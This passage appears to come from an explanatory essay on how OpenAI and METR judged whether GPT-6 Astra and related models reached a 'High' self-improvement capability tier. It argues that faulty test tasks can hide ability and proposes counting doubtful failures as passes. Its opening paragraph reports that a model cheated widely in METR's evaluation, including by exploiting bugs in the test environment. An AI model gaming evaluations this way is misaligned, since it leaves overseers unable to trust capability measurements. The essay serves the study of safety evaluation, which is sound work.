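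METR, an outside evaluator, also had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. It found so much cheating in its time horizon evaluation, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment, that it didn't consider the result robust. Counting those attempts as successes could overstate the model's ability, while counting them as failures could miss tasks it might have solved honestly. METR used other evidence to judge that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. That seems a much higher bar than matching one mid-career engineer, so METR's judgment doesn't settle whether the model had reached High.

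OpenAI's verdict changed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol remained below that tier. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra.

This suggests that GPT-6 Astra may not have been far below the threshold, though it doesn't show that the earlier verdict was wrong, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer model. If faulty tasks hid as much ability as OpenAI's models gained between the two releases, GPT-6 Astra could have been High at release.

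### Counting doubtful failures as passes

In its biology tests, OpenAI already has a way to avoid mistaking a low score for a lack of capability. Its models often refuse to answer dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore calculates a second score that counts each refusal as a correct answer. On one set of 60 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, well below the experts' 80%. With refusals counted as correct, it scored 90%. The true figure is probably in between, but OpenAI uses the higher one to avoid underestimating the model.

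A company could do the same with coding tasks. Reviewers would read each failure and mark the ones that might be the task's fault, and the company would count all of those as passes. In the example with 30 unfair tasks, correcting both scores this way would raise the model's from 60% to 90% and the engineers' from 63% to 93%. A company that saw those corrected scores would be much less likely to rule out the capability than one that saw the model score 60% and assumed engineers would score 95%. If a model still scored far below the engineers after this correction, faulty tasks couldn't explain the gap, and the company would have a much stronger case that the capability was missing.

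The company also needs a rule for cases where the corrected scores are close. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities". The model had reached the minimum scores that OpenAI would expect from a High model, so OpenAI couldn't rule out High capability. OpenAI later announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in a newer model, and then rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

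That rule is cautious when a model passes the tests, but it doesn't protect against faulty tests that make a capable model fail. OpenAI could extend it by treating a model as High whenever doubtful tasks could account for the whole gap to the threshold. Some models would then get safeguards they didn't need, which could delay releases and annoy users, but OpenAI could avoid much of this by checking the doubtful tasks first.

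For GPT-6 Astra, that would have meant checking about nine unsolved bugs. OpenAI could have given each one to a research engineer who hadn't worked on the experiment, with the same files and tools as the model. At two days per bug, the check would have taken about 18 days of engineers' time.
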